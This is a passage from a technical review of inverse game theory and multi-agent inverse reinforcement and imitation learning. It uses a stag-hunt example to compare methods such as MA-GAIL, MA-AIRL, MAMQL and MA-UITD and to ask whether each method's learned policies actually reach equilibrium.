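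Road congestion shows how this is possible. Here an event is "I use this road and L drivers use it in total", and its value is minus the resulting delay. We can find the probability of each total by adding the other drivers one at a time. If two others each use the road independently with probability 0.5, the chances that zero, one or two of them use it are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If a third uses it with probability 0.2, the chance of exactly one driver becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. With 100 drivers, this takes a few thousand small calculations instead of a sum over 2⁹⁹ combinations.

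Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that similar shortcuts work for several other kinds of games. In polymatrix games, each player plays a separate two-player game against each other player, and its payoffs are added up. In scheduling games, players choose machines for their jobs, and each player wants to minimize the total running time of the jobs on its machine. The method also covers correlated equilibria if the observer can write them as a mixture of a manageable number of independent profiles. If the same players appear in several games, such as a road network with different closures each day, the observer can put all the inequalities into one linear program.

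Requiring each player's values to add up to 1 rules out the all-zero reward, but in graphical games it still allows constant payoffs, such as 1/4 for each of a hunter's four payoffs. One proposal for avoiding these is to require non-negative values and choose the ones with the highest entropy. But entropy is highest when all the values are equal, so this rule would select the constant payoffs it was meant to exclude.

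The problem becomes much harder if the observer doesn't know the structure of the game, such as who affects whom. Suppose the observer watches several games, each with a short list of possible structures, and the players' values are the same in every game. Finding values and structures that together fit the observed play is NP-hard if at least one action must make a difference to each player, so experts believe that no efficient algorithm can do it in general.

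The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into an inverse game. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to each variable to satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Kuleshov and Schrijvers create one player per variable, one game per clause, and an extra player with only one action. In each game, the extra player affects one of the three players named in the clause, but the observer doesn't know which. The affected player takes the action that would make its part of the clause true.

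Other observations in the construction force each player to be indifferent between "true" and "false" when the extra player doesn't affect it, so it must prefer one of them when the extra player does. Its values are the same in every game, so it can't prefer "true" in one and "false" in another. Choosing a consistent structure for every game therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case. With one game and five possible structures, the observer can solve five linear programs. But 20 games with three possible structures each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and as the number of games grows, every known method needs an impractically long search in some cases.

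Even with a known structure, rational players can be harder to learn from than imperfect ones. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers games where one player commits to a strategy and another responds. It notes that similar inverse problems with perfectly rational players can require an intractable amount of computation or data, and develops an efficient method for players with bounded rationality. This fits the earlier finding that soft play can be more informative than exact play.

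### Payoffs against deviations

Kuleshov and Schrijvers list the possible deviations, but this isn't always practical. A water user can choose any of infinitely many amounts, and a player in a Markov game with 72 states and four actions has 4⁷² deterministic policies. Goktas and colleagues search for the most profitable deviations instead. Their method resembles a contest in which one side chooses payoff parameters θ to make the observed profile σ look stable, and the other chooses deviations y to show that it isn't:

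min over θ, max over y of Σ [uᵢ(yᵢ, σ₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(σ; θ)], summing over players i.

For given parameters, the inner maximum is the exploitability of σ, the sum of the players' possible gains from deviating. As with the Nash gap, the search for y splits into one single-player problem for each player.

Suppose each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4 and the only unknown is x, the value of a hare. On average, hunting stag earns 3, hunting hare earns x, and the observed mixture earns 2.25 + 0.25x. If x is below 3, the best deviation is to always hunt stag, and the two hunters gain a total of (3 − x)/2. If x is above 3, the best deviation is to always hunt hare, and the total gain is 3(x − 3)/2. To reduce this gain, the first side raises x when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, until x reaches its true value of 3.

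The objective is convex in θ if each player's gain from every fixed deviation is convex in θ. This holds when payoffs are linear in θ, because the gains are then linear and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Convex payoffs aren't enough, because each gain is the difference between two payoffs. If each player's payoff is also concave in its own strategy, simple gradient methods find a solution. They alternate small steps on θ and on the deviations, and the average of the choices comes within ε of the best possible result after on the order of 1/ε² steps.

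Convexity rules out bad local minima, but the solution needn't be unique. If both hunters always hunt stag, the objective is zero for every x up to 4. A search that starts at x = 1 stays there, while one that starts at 10 moves down to about 4. The answer depends on the starting point, so the observer still needs one of the selection rules discussed earlier, or more data.

The solutions to this inverse problem form a convex set, even though the equilibria of the hunters' game don't. If two values of x fit the data, so does any average of them, because each inequality is linear in x when the strategies are fixed. But an average of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium, because changing one hunter's strategy changes which action is best for the other. For example, if each hunter hunts stag half the time, which is halfway between the joint stag hunt and the joint hare hunt, each would do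 better to hunt hare.

In a Markov game, values are still linear in the rewards, so the problem stays convex in θ if the rewards are linear in θ. Finding a player's best deviation is harder, because a policy affects several steps and its value generally isn't concave in the policy. Policy-gradient methods can still find the best deviation under suitable conditions. If the payoffs come from a neural network, the problem usually isn't convex in the network's parameters, and the guarantee no longer applies.

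The method needs an oracle, a routine that returns the gradients of the payoffs (how the payoffs would change with small changes in the parameters or strategies). For sampled behaviour, Goktas and colleagues use a stochastic oracle, which gives noisy gradient estimates that are correct on average. An observer could obtain these estimates by simulating the game many times, but a record of past play isn't enough because it doesn't include what would have happened after most deviations. The observer therefore needs a working model of the game in which only the payoff parameters are unknown.

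Goktas and colleagues also extend the method to find a simulacrum, a combination of payoffs and an equilibrium that reproduces the observations on average. This is useful when, for example, the observer sees market prices but not each buyer's strategy. The problem is harder because the strategies are also unknown. If the observer already knew the payoffs and the observations contained no information about behaviour, finding a simulacrum would mean finding an equilibrium. Their method runs in polynomial time under its assumptions, but no polynomial-time method can find exact simulacra in every general-sum game unless PPAD-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

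They tested the approach in simulated markets, where it recovered buyers' valuations from equilibrium outcomes. They also used it to forecast prices in the Spanish electricity market, where it outperformed ARIMA, a widely used statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. This is evidence that the equilibrium model can be useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the inferred payoffs were right, because nobody could compare them with the real participants' payoffs and different payoffs can lead to similar prices.

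Cui and colleagues also avoid listing complete deviations by writing equilibrium as a variational inequality, which requires that no player can gain from a small move in any permitted direction. They tested this approach on firms setting prices, drivers in a road network, and games where players care only about the total of the others' actions.

### Players who are still learning

The methods so far mostly treat the observed behaviour as stable. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, drop this assumption for advertisers in online auctions, who keep adjusting their bids as competitors and search terms change. They assume only that over the whole record, an advertiser does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single bid. If bᵗ is the profile of bids in round t and vᵢ is what a click is worth to advertiser i, the advertiser has regret at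 most ε when

(1/T) Σ uᵢ(bᵗ; vᵢ) ≥ (1/T) Σ uᵢ(b′, b₋ᵢᵗ; vᵢ) − ε for every fixed bid b′,

where both sums run over the T rounds. In a stable Nash equilibrium no fixed alternative would do better, so the condition holds with ε = 0. But it can also hold when behaviour keeps changing or players coordinate. It doesn't require them to have correct beliefs about one another, as the method of Bajari and colleagues does.

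Suppose the hunters hunt stag together on odd days and hare on even days. Each earns 3.5 on average. Against the same partner, always hunting stag would have earned 2 and always hunting hare would have earned 3, so each hunter's regret is −0.5. Treating this as one mixed equilibrium would give a hare a value of 2, the same mistake as with the pooled villages. With the low-regret condition, any value x that satisfies

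−2ε ≤ x ≤ 4 + 2ε

fits, including the true value of 3.

It is reasonable to expect low regret from a learner because simple algorithms achieve it. Hartline describes one, exponential weights, that chooses an action more often the better it would have done so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n) if it uses a suitable learning rate. For a hunter, this bound is about 0.67 after 100 days and 0.067 after 10,000, whatever the partner does. Always choosing the action with the best record so far isn't enough, because some sequences of payoffs can make that choice wrong every time.

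If every player has vanishing regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one action regardless of the signal. This is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, which also rules out gains from deviations that depend on the signal. Because the observer assumes less about the players, a wider range of payoffs can fit the observed play.

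In the auctions, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks them by their bids multiplied by a score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Its payoff is the value of its expected clicks minus their expected cost. Let ΔP(b′) be the change in its average click probability if it had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average cost. Then v and ε must satisfy

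v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of pairs (v, ε) that satisfy all these inequalities the rationalizable set. It is convex because the inequalities are linear in v and ε.

A higher bid that would have won extra clicks puts an upper limit on v, the value of a click to the advertiser, and a lower bid that would have saved money puts a lower limit on it. Suppose a higher bid would have added 0.02 clicks per auction and cost $0.03 more, or $1.50 per extra click. If the advertiser has zero regret, that bid would have been no better for it, so a click is worth at most $1.50. If a lower bid would have lost 0.02 clicks per auction and saved $0.02, a click is worth at least $1. Allowing a regret of ε dollars per auction widens the range to between 1 − 50ε and 1.50 + 50ε dollars.

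Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the extra clicks would have cost only $1 each and the lower bid would have saved $1.50 per lost click, no v satisfies both limits until ε reaches $0.005, where v = $1.25. The smallest ε that fits is therefore the least regret the advertiser could have had relative to the best fixed bid, whatever its value per click.

The observer can estimate the whole set from a single curve showing how ΔC changes with ΔP. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of sampled auctions. An earlier method that assumed a static Nash equilibrium had a rate of N^(−1/3), so dropping that assumption worsens the rate by only a factor of (log N)^(1/3), or about 2.4 with a million auctions.

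Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They chose nine accounts from advertisers in the same industry who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used algorithms. For each listing (an ad with its own bid), they picked the value that gave the smallest regret relative to the payoff from the best fixed bid.

About 30% of listings in each account had almost no regret, or negative regret. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.4. A relative regret of 0.2 means the advertiser earned 80% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Average bids were around 60% of the estimated values, and advertisers bid slightly less relative to value on listings with more regret. The researchers suggest that advertisers were still learning what to bid on the high-regret listings, and in one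 example the bid was rising during the week.

Choosing the value with the smallest regret assumes that the advertiser did as well as the data allow, which is a stronger assumption than low regret. For the hunters who alternate, this rule would value a hare at 2, where their regret would be −1, instead of at its true value of 3. The method also assumes that a click's value stays the same all week. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that changes in value might explain why a few listings' bids appear to exceed the value of a click. Such changes could also produce high regret without any learning. The Bing data can't show how accurate the estimated values are without independent information on what clicks were worth.

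*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) later adapted the method to auctions for ad impressions, which arrive at random. The rationalizable set is still easy to compute because the payoff remains linear in the advertiser's value. But Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in general games the set can have any shape, so weakening the assumption about behaviour doesn't by itself make the inverse problem easier.

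## Have neural methods reached the equilibrium they aim at?

Most of the methods described so far need either a model of the game or a set of states and actions small enough to list. Since 2018, researchers have used neural networks to learn policies and rewards from recorded play when neither is available. Four of these neural methods work in general-sum games. Three start from some kind of equilibrium condition, and the fourth starts from what each player believes the others will do. Their tests measure how much the learned players earn and how closely the inferred rewards match the true ones, but not how much a player could gain by deviating, so nobody knows how close the learned profiles are to an equilibrium.

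### Fooling a classifier

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL, a single-agent method, to games. The extended method, MA-GAIL, gives each player a discriminator, a neural network that takes a state and the player's action and estimates whether the pair came from the demonstrators or from the learned policy. Training alternates between improving the discriminators and changing the policies to fool them. Each discriminator's output serves as its player's reward.

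Suppose the demonstrators always hunt stag and a machine hunts stag with probability 0.9. If the discriminator receives equally many actions from each, its best estimate of the probability that an action came from a demonstrator is 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53 for a stag hunt and 0 for a hare hunt. This pushes the machine towards stag. Once the machine always hunts stag, the estimate for a stag hunt is 0.5 and the push disappears.

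Song and colleagues derive MA-GAIL from the Nash condition. Ideally, each player's learned policy would play with the other demonstrators, and training would match the resulting occupancy measure (how often play visits each state and action) to the demonstrators'. The demonstrators aren't available during training, so MA-GAIL has the learned policies play with each other. In theory, both versions have the same solution, the demonstrators' own policies.

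The derivation also assumes that the inferred rewards have a unique highest-entropy equilibrium. For the hunters' true payoffs, that equilibrium is the mixed one, where each hunter gets 3, even if the demonstrators always hunted stag.

Separate discriminators can also miss how players coordinate. Suppose both hunters hunt stag in half the recorded villages and hare in the other half. If two policies each choose stag half the time, independently, neither discriminator can tell them from the real hunters, but their Nash gap is still 0.5. A discriminator given both actions would detect the difference, because the two real hunters in a village always choose the same prey.

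Song and colleagues tested MA-GAIL on simulated particles that move around a plane. In one cooperative task, a speaker who knows the goal guides a listener who can move. A version of MA-GAIL for players with a shared reward reached expert level with 200 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, which learns each player's actions directly from the demonstrations, remained far below that level with 400. In another test, walkers carried a plank over rougher ground than the demonstrators had faced. They failed 26.2% of the time with MA-GAIL and 39.8% with cloning.

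In the competitive tasks, Song and colleagues matched players trained by different methods against each other. In keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary gets in its way. A cloned agent scored 24.22 against a cloned adversary, while an MA-GAIL agent scored 28.73 against the same adversary. The cloned pair was not in equilibrium, because the cloned agent could have gained at least 4.51 by switching policies. The paper doesn't include a comparison like this for a pair of MA-GAIL players.

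### Responding to actions instead of averages

When MA-GAIL succeeds, its discriminators output 0.5 everywhere, so they contain no information about rewards. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL to recover rewards as well as policies, and to allow for mistakes by demonstrators, which Nash equilibrium rules out.

"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a new target, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. It is based on a process in which players take turns revising their actions. Each player looks at the others' current actions and chooses its own with probability proportional to exp(λ × payoff). In a one-shot game, the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions, which is the same wherever the process starts. In a Markov game, Q-values replace payoffs, and the calculation works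 backwards from the last step.

In an ordinary soft equilibrium, players respond to the others' average behaviour. Here they respond to actual actions, so their choices are correlated. At λ = 1, a hunter chooses stag with probability 0.73 if the partner is on stag and 0.05 if the partner is on hare. The two concepts then give these predictions:

| Outcome | Stochastic best response | Soft equilibrium |
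|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| One of each | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Both hunt hare | 0.81 | 0.88 |

A single distribution avoids the need to choose among equilibria, but it also excludes behaviour that real players might show. At λ = 4, the hunters hunt stag together only 0.03% of the time, and even less often as λ grows. The true payoffs therefore can't explain a village of highly rational hunters who hunt stag every day, although doing so is a Nash equilibrium.

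To fit rewards by maximum likelihood, an observer needs the probability of each joint action, which generally has no simple formula. Yu and colleagues instead use a pseudolikelihood, the product of each player's probability of choosing its action given the others' actions. These conditional probabilities have a simple formula. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, maximizing the pseudolikelihood gives the same reward parameters as maximizing the true likelihood, provided the demonstrators are in this kind of equilibrium.

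For the hunters, the pseudolikelihood works surprisingly well. The log-odds of hunting stag are 1 when the partner hunts stag and −3 when the partner hunts hare, and these values are exactly the two payoff differences. A record of one ordinary soft equilibrium gave only one equation for the two differences.

The extra information comes from assuming that each hunter reacts to the other's actual choice. Suppose the hunters instead choose independently, as in the soft equilibrium at λ = 1. Each hunts stag 6% of the time whatever the other does, so the log-odds of hunting stag are −2.76 whether the partner hunts stag or hare. The observer would wrongly conclude that a hunter prefers hare even when the partner hunts stag.

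MA-AIRL also changes the discriminator so that it retains a reward. If qᵢ is player i's current policy, the discriminator has the form

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

When the policy matches the demonstrators', Dᵢ is still 0.5, but fᵢ equals ln qᵢ, which shows how good each action is relative to the others. The method splits fᵢ into a reward and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), to absorb some of the uncertainty about when rewards arrive. But the learned policies choose actions independently in each state, so they can't reproduce the correlation in the target equilibrium. Two machines that matched the hunters' 15% overall rate of hunting stag would hunt stag together 2% of the time instead of 11%.

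Yu and colleagues trained on 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. These are the average returns in the two cooperative tasks:

| Players | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random | −391.3 | −125.8 |

In keep-away, the average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for MA-GAIL. The expert agent in that task scored −6.80 against the expert adversary but −7.37 against the MA-AIRL adversary. If the adversary's reward is the opposite of the agent's, the expert adversary could have scored higher by switching to the MA-AIRL adversary's policy, so the demonstrators weren't in equilibrium. The difference between the two scores is less than twice the spread across training runs, so it may be partly noise.

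### Averaging over the other players

Several later methods built on MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, for example by adding an attention mechanism or sharing parameters between agents, as *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes. Haynam and colleagues removed the discriminators altogether. Their method, MAMQL, has four parts:

1. **An averaged critic.** A critic is a network that estimates Q-values. Player i's critic Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) estimates the value of its own action, averaged over what the other players' current policies would do.
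2. **A Boltzmann policy.** Player i chooses action aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(λQ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)), so the method doesn't need a separate policy network.
3. **A single-agent loss.** With the others' policies fixed, player i faces a single-agent problem. The method can then train the critic with the loss from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that infers Q-values from demonstrations.
4. **Reward recovery.** The critic implies an average reward for each of the player's actions. A second network looks for a full reward function with those averages.

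The loss in the third part is

(1 − γ) E[Vᵢ(s₀)] − E[φ(R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))], with R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γVᵢ(s′) and φ(x) = x − x²/4.

The first expectation is over starting states and the second over the demonstrations. Vᵢ is a soft value that includes the policy's entropy. Minimizing the loss raises the implied rewards R̄ᵢ of demonstrated actions while keeping the starting value low, which lowers the value of actions the demonstrators avoided. The x²/4 term stops the rewards from growing without limit, since φ peaks at x = 2.

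Strictly, R̄ᵢ should use the next state's value averaged over the other players' possible actions, but Haynam and colleagues use the value of the single recorded next state. They acknowledge that this introduces bias, but expect it to matter less once the learned players behave like the demonstrators. They also give the entropy in Vᵢ a weight of 1, so the Boltzmann policy is a soft best response only when λ = 1.

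Recovering full rewards from averages brings back an earlier difficulty. Suppose the hunters are in the soft equilibrium at λ = 1, and the critic recovers hunter 1's average rewards perfectly: 0.24 for stag and 3 for hare. Many payoff tables have these averages. If the second network favours small rewards, measured by the sum of their squares, it will choose this one:

| Hunter 1's payoff | True | Recovered |
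|---|---|---|
| Stag with a stag hunter | 4 | 0.02 |
| Hare against a stag hunter | 3 | 0.20 |
| Stag against a hare hunter | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hare with a hare hunter | 3 | 3.18 |

The inferred payoffs against a hare hunter are roughly right because the partner nearly always hunts hare. Those against a stag hunter are far too low and in the wrong order, so hunting stag together is no longer an equilibrium. Haynam and colleagues use a regularization term here, though its form may differ from the one in this example.

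### Close to expert returns

They tested MAMQL in three simulated environments:

- **Gems.** A red and a blue agent move around a grid for 45 steps. Each earns 1 for a gem of its own colour. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but the agents can collect them only if both are standing on purple gems at the same moment.
- **Overcooked.** Two cooks prepare onion soup in a cramped kitchen. Each gets 10 whenever either of them delivers a soup, so their interests are identical.
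- **Intersection.** Four cars approach a crossing and can slow down, keep their speed or speed up. A car gets 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision. Discounting gives each car a reason to go first.

All the demonstrators were artificial agents. Haynam and colleagues trained the experts for Gems and the intersection by reinforcement learning and used an existing agent for Overcooked. For comparison, they ran behavioural cloning, MA-AIRL and two versions of IQ-Learn. One version trained each agent separately, and the other gave each agent a critic that took everyone's actions as input. These are the average returns over 1,000 episodes, with the Gems figures given per agent:

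| Players | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL did best in every environment. It nearly matched the experts at the intersection and earned 90% of their return in Gems, but only 54% in Overcooked. In Gems, its agents picked up their own gems on the way to purple ones, while agents trained with the joint-action version of IQ-Learn went only for purple ones. MAMQL also needed fewer training episodes than the baselines, and its reward error and behavioural error (how far its actions differed from the experts') were several times lower.

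The intersection score of 1.72 is hard to interpret because Haynam and colleagues define return as the sum over all agents, which would make the maximum 8, but describe the table entries as averages. If 1.72 is the average per car, nearly every car arrives safely, but if it is the total for all four cars, even the experts often crash.

### The missing deviation test

Haynam and colleagues say that their MAMQL policies "empirically satisfy a generalized version of the Nash Equilibrium", similar to that of Peters and colleagues. But Peters and colleagues impose first-order Nash conditions on continuous trajectories, while MAMQL's equation describes a soft equilibrium. Haynam and colleagues' experiments don't test either condition, because they report returns, reward error and behavioural error, but not what any agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

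The Boltzmann form of the policies isn't evidence of equilibrium either, because any policy that gives every action positive probability has this form for some critic. For example, a critic with values ln 0.6 and ln 0.4 at λ = 1 produces a policy in which a hunter chooses stag 60% of the time. An observer can also find rewards that make this critic correct, whatever the true payoffs are.

Even an exact soft equilibrium under the true rewards could have a large Nash gap. At λ = 1, the entropy bound from earlier allows a gap of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per step in Gems, where agents have five actions. Over 45 steps this adds up to 72, while the experts earn only 14.42. The real gap is probably much smaller, but the theory doesn't show this.

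High returns can sometimes limit the gap. If the intersection scores are averages per car, the four cars earn 4 × 1.71 = 6.84 together. None can earn more than 2, so the worst-off car earns at least 0.84 and, ignoring discounting, could gain at most 1.16 by deviating, which is a loose limit. Gems has no similar limit, because an agent's best possible return depends on where the gems are and how the other agent behaves.

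A low behavioural error doesn't mean that a method has reached equilibrium, because the experts may never have visited the states that a deviating player would reach. Bergerault and colleagues show that even a perfect match on the recorded states can leave a large equilibrium gap.

A direct test would look for profitable deviations in the simulator:

1. Freeze the learned policies of all the players except one.
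2. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for that player on its true reward. Start some runs from its learned policy, some from the expert's policy and some from scratch.
3. Measure the best new policy on fresh episodes and subtract what the player earned before.
4. Repeat for each player and report the largest gain.

If two machines each hunt stag with probability 0.9, a search for the best deviation should find that either machine can gain 0.06 by always hunting stag. In larger games the search gives only a lower bound on the possible gain, so researchers should test it on a profile with a known profitable deviation. They should also run it on the experts. If an expert car could gain 0.5 by deviating, the same gain for a learned car might just reflect accurate copying.

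To test for soft equilibrium instead, they would add the same entropy term to the returns before and after the deviation. Either test requires searching for deviations by only eight players across the three environments, and the simulators and true rewards already exist.

Researchers could also check for equilibrium in Overcooked without any training, by pairing one learned cook with one expert cook. If this pair scored more than the learned pair's 13.23, a learned cook could gain by switching to the expert's policy, so the learned pair wouldn't be in equilibrium. A lower score would be inconclusive, because some other policy might still do better.

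### Beliefs in place of an imposed equilibrium

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, wanted to infer rewards from recordings of animals, for which no simulator exists. MA-UITD uses only the recording, while MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL and the main version of MAMQL all need to try out their policies during training. Its framework doesn't require the players to be in equilibrium. Each player responds softly to a belief about what the others will do.

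The method describes each state by features and assumes that a player's reward is a weighted sum of them. It learns successor features, which are the discounted total of each feature that the player can expect after an action. Suppose one feature is a share in a stag, with weight 4, the other is a hare, with weight 3, and γ = 0.9. For a hunter who expects joint stag hunts forever, the successor features are 10 and 0, so the value is 40. If the hunter takes a hare today and returns to joint stag hunts tomorrow, they are 9 and 1, so the value is 39.

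Two losses train the model. One raises the value of the recorded actions relative to alternatives. The other makes the successor features consistent over time, so that their value at each step equals the next state's features plus γ times their value at the next step. Because the data include the other players' actions, the method can average over their behaviour without a separate model of them.

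This shortcut assumes equilibrium again. Zhang and colleagues assume that each player's beliefs match the other players' recorded behavior. If every player has correct beliefs and responds softly to them, the profile is a soft equilibrium by their own definition. A hunter who goes for stag because of a wrong expectation would still mislead the observer. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work.

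They compared MA-UITD with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in three games with discrete actions. In Simple Spread, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In a new version of Gems, the agents can take their own gems for 1 each or a purple gem for 6 each. These are the results for those two games:

| Players | Spread: return | Spread: reward correlation | Gems: return | Gems: reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
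| Expert | −21.59 | – | 3.58 | – |
| MA-UITD | −21.85 | 0.94 | 2.95 | 0.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.14 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −28.10 | −0.14 | 2.59 | 0.14 |

MA-UITD also came closest to the experts in the third game, where one agent tries to keep another from a landmark. In the same comparison, MA-AIRL did far better than MAMQL in Simple Spread, although it had come last or nearly last in every test by Haynam and colleagues. The ranking therefore depends on the task and perhaps on who tunes the methods. MAMQL earned 72% of the expert return in Gems even though its inferred rewards were almost unrelated to the true ones, so good returns are weak evidence that a method has found the right rewards.

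The Gems demonstrations also mix two ways of playing. In half of them the experts cooperate to take the purple gem, and in the other half each expert takes its own gem. MA-UITD's agents reproduced this mixture fairly well, with purple gems making up 45% of those they collected.

But matching the mixture doesn't make the agents' policies an equilibrium. Suppose each agent had to commit to one kind of gem at the start, and its partner chose purple half the time. Choosing purple would earn 3 on average and choosing its own colour would earn 1, so an agent that mixed equally could gain 1 by always choosing purple. The real agents can watch each other move, which may help them coordinate, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a Nash gap, which would show whether they do.

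With continuous actions, MA-UITD's agents earned 3.98 in Gems, more than the experts' 3.34, so they weren't simply reproducing the experts' behaviour. They did worse than the experts in the other two games, especially as the adversary in the competitive game, where they scored −2.29 compared with the expert's −0.06.

The most distinctive test used recordings of five pairs of mice. To get a reward, both mice had to go to the same zone, and over time one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their location, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partners. The tests of MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL and MAMQL lack such evidence from real behaviour.

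However, nobody knows the mice's true rewards. The model adds separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between the two mice, so it has no term for both being in the same reward zone. A follower that wanted only food might therefore appear to value closeness for its own sake.

### Methods that measure the Nash gap

Some recent imitation methods aim directly at a small Nash gap. They learn policies without inferring rewards, and they need to query experts during training. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proposes two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games. The first uses a best-response routine, and halving its target gap multiplies the number of queries by about 16. The second doesn't need this routine, but halving the gap multiplies the number of queries by about 256. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds an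 exploration phase that covers the states players are likely to be able to reach, and extends the guarantee to general-sum games with any number of players.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a neural method. One player follows the expert policy while the other explores, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions. The method records the expert's replies, swaps the roles, and then applies behavioural cloning to the new records, so the resulting policies are trained on expert responses to unusual play.

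In the first test, two agents race to a goal on a small grid. With two of the three state representations, ordinary cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly but left a substantial Nash gap. With the third, which was learned, the gap fell to zero. In tic-tac-toe, where the gap could also be measured, neural cloning failed to reduce it and the exploring method succeeded.

Connect Four is too large for an exact calculation, so they tested the learned first player against an approximate best response. It won 21% of games, while a cloned player won none. Against the weakest of five imperfect opponents, the learned player won 97% and the cloned player 54%. An equilibrium policy would have won every game, because the first player can always force a win in Connect Four. The exploring method is therefore still far from equilibrium in this game, although it is much harder to exploit than cloning.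 Their theory extends to general-sum games, but all these experiments used zero-sum games, with solvers that could supply the best move in any position.

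## Does copying equilibrium play closely produce an equilibrium?

A learner can copy every recorded action and still be far from equilibrium, because a player who deviates may lead the game into situations the demonstrators never faced.

### Measuring how close a copy is

Bergerault and colleagues measure the error of behavioural cloning by comparing learned and demonstrated action probabilities in the states that the demonstrators visit:

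ε_BC = maxᵢ E[ Σ |πᵢ(aᵢ | s) − πᵢᴱ(aᵢ | s)| ], summing over player i's actions.

The average E is taken over the states the demonstrators visit, with later visits discounted. If the demonstrators always hunt stag and a machine hunts stag with probability 0.9, the error is |0.9 − 1| + |0.1 − 0| = 0.2.

Occupancy matching compares how often learned and demonstrated play reach each state and take each action there. The state occupancy measure μ(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in state s, and the state-action occupancy measure is ρ(s, a) = μ(s)π(a | s). The matching error ε_ρ is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and demonstrated values of ρ. If the demonstrators always hunt stag together, but two machines each hunt stag independently with probability 0.9, the machines hunt it together 81% of the time. Other action pairs make up the remaining 19%, so ε_ρ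 = 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, either error limits the value gap:

ValueGap ≤ ε_ρ/(1 − γ) and ValueGap ≤ nε_BC/(1 − γ)².

The first bound holds because a player's value is its average reward under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. For hunters who meet every day with γ = 0.9, the bound limits the value gap to 7.6 in their usual payoffs, and the actual gap is 4.6. The second bound is weaker because cloning errors can compound. One wrong action may take the players to an unfamiliar state, where they make more mistakes. Tang and colleagues find the same pattern in games with H steps, where the bound grows with H² for cloning but only with H for methods that practise in the environment and compare whole runs of play.

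### A valley the demonstrators never enter

Neither error limits the Nash gap in this way, as an example with a few states shows. Two hunters start at a camp, where each gets 3 on the first day. If hunter 1 stays nearby, both move to a valley that has only hares, and each gets 3 a day from then on. If hunter 1 crosses a pass, both move to a second valley, where they play the usual stag hunt every day.

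The demonstrators would both hunt hare in the second valley, so hunter 1 has nothing to gain by crossing. They stay, and this is an equilibrium. Two machines copy everything in the record perfectly, so their cloning error, matching error and value gap are all zero. But the record doesn't show what to do in the second valley. Suppose the machines would hunt stag there.

| | Demonstrators | Machines |
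|---|---|---|
| At the camp | Stay | Stay |
| In the second valley | Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag |
| Nash gap from the camp | 0 | 9 |

Machine 1 could cross the pass and get 4 a day instead of 3 from the second day on. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted gain is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and it grows as γ approaches 1.

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium of the second valley, so the machines behave sensibly in each place considered on its own. But staying at the camp is a mistake when leaving would lead to a joint stag hunt. This couldn't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because all equilibria of the second valley would be worth the same to hunter 1.

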